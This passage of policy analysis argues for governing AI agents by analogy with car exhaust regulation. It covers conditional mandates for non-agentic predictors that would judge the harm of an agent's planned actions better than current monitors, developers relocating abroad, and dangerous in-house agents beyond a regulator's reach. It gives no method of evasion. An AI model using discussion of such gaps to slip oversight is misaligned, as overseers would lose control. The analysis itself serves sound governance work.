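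The catalytic converter existed as a prototype when Congress set its limits on car exhaust, but no one has shown that a non-agentic system can do most of an agent's work. A mandate now would amount to a ban on agents. However, a law can be written to take effect only once the technology exists, as California's early exhaust rules were. A government could promise that once a non-agentic system passes a set test, such as predicting the harm from an agent's planned actions more reliably than existing monitors, companies will have to use one for certain dangerous tasks. The requirement would cover only work where a predictor is useful, and it would cost companies nothing until a system passed. Its main weakness is that established companies would have little reason to help anyone build a system that passes, as carmakers had little reason to help converter makers.

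Developers can also move to another country, but rules on the sale of AI services can still apply to them, just as carmakers had to meet American limits to sell cars in America, wherever they built them. Arbel notes that Korean, Japanese and Chinese manufacturers redesigned their products to qualify for American energy-efficiency incentives, and he expects a credit for certified AI systems to influence foreign developers too. A country with a large market therefore has considerable power over companies abroad, which is a good answer to the problem of relocation as far as products are concerned.

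Rules on products sold in a country's market work poorly for AI systems that a company uses only in-house. A car doesn't pollute until someone drives it, but an AI agent that does research inside a laboratory can be dangerous before the company sells anything. Some of the most powerful systems are used this way, and a developer that moved abroad could keep using them out of the regulator's reach. Countries could limit the problem by agreeing on common rules or by restricting access to the advanced chips and data centres that such work requires. A country acting alone could still fund a safe design, buy it for its own agencies and require it in products sold on its market, but it couldn't make a foreign laboratory use it.
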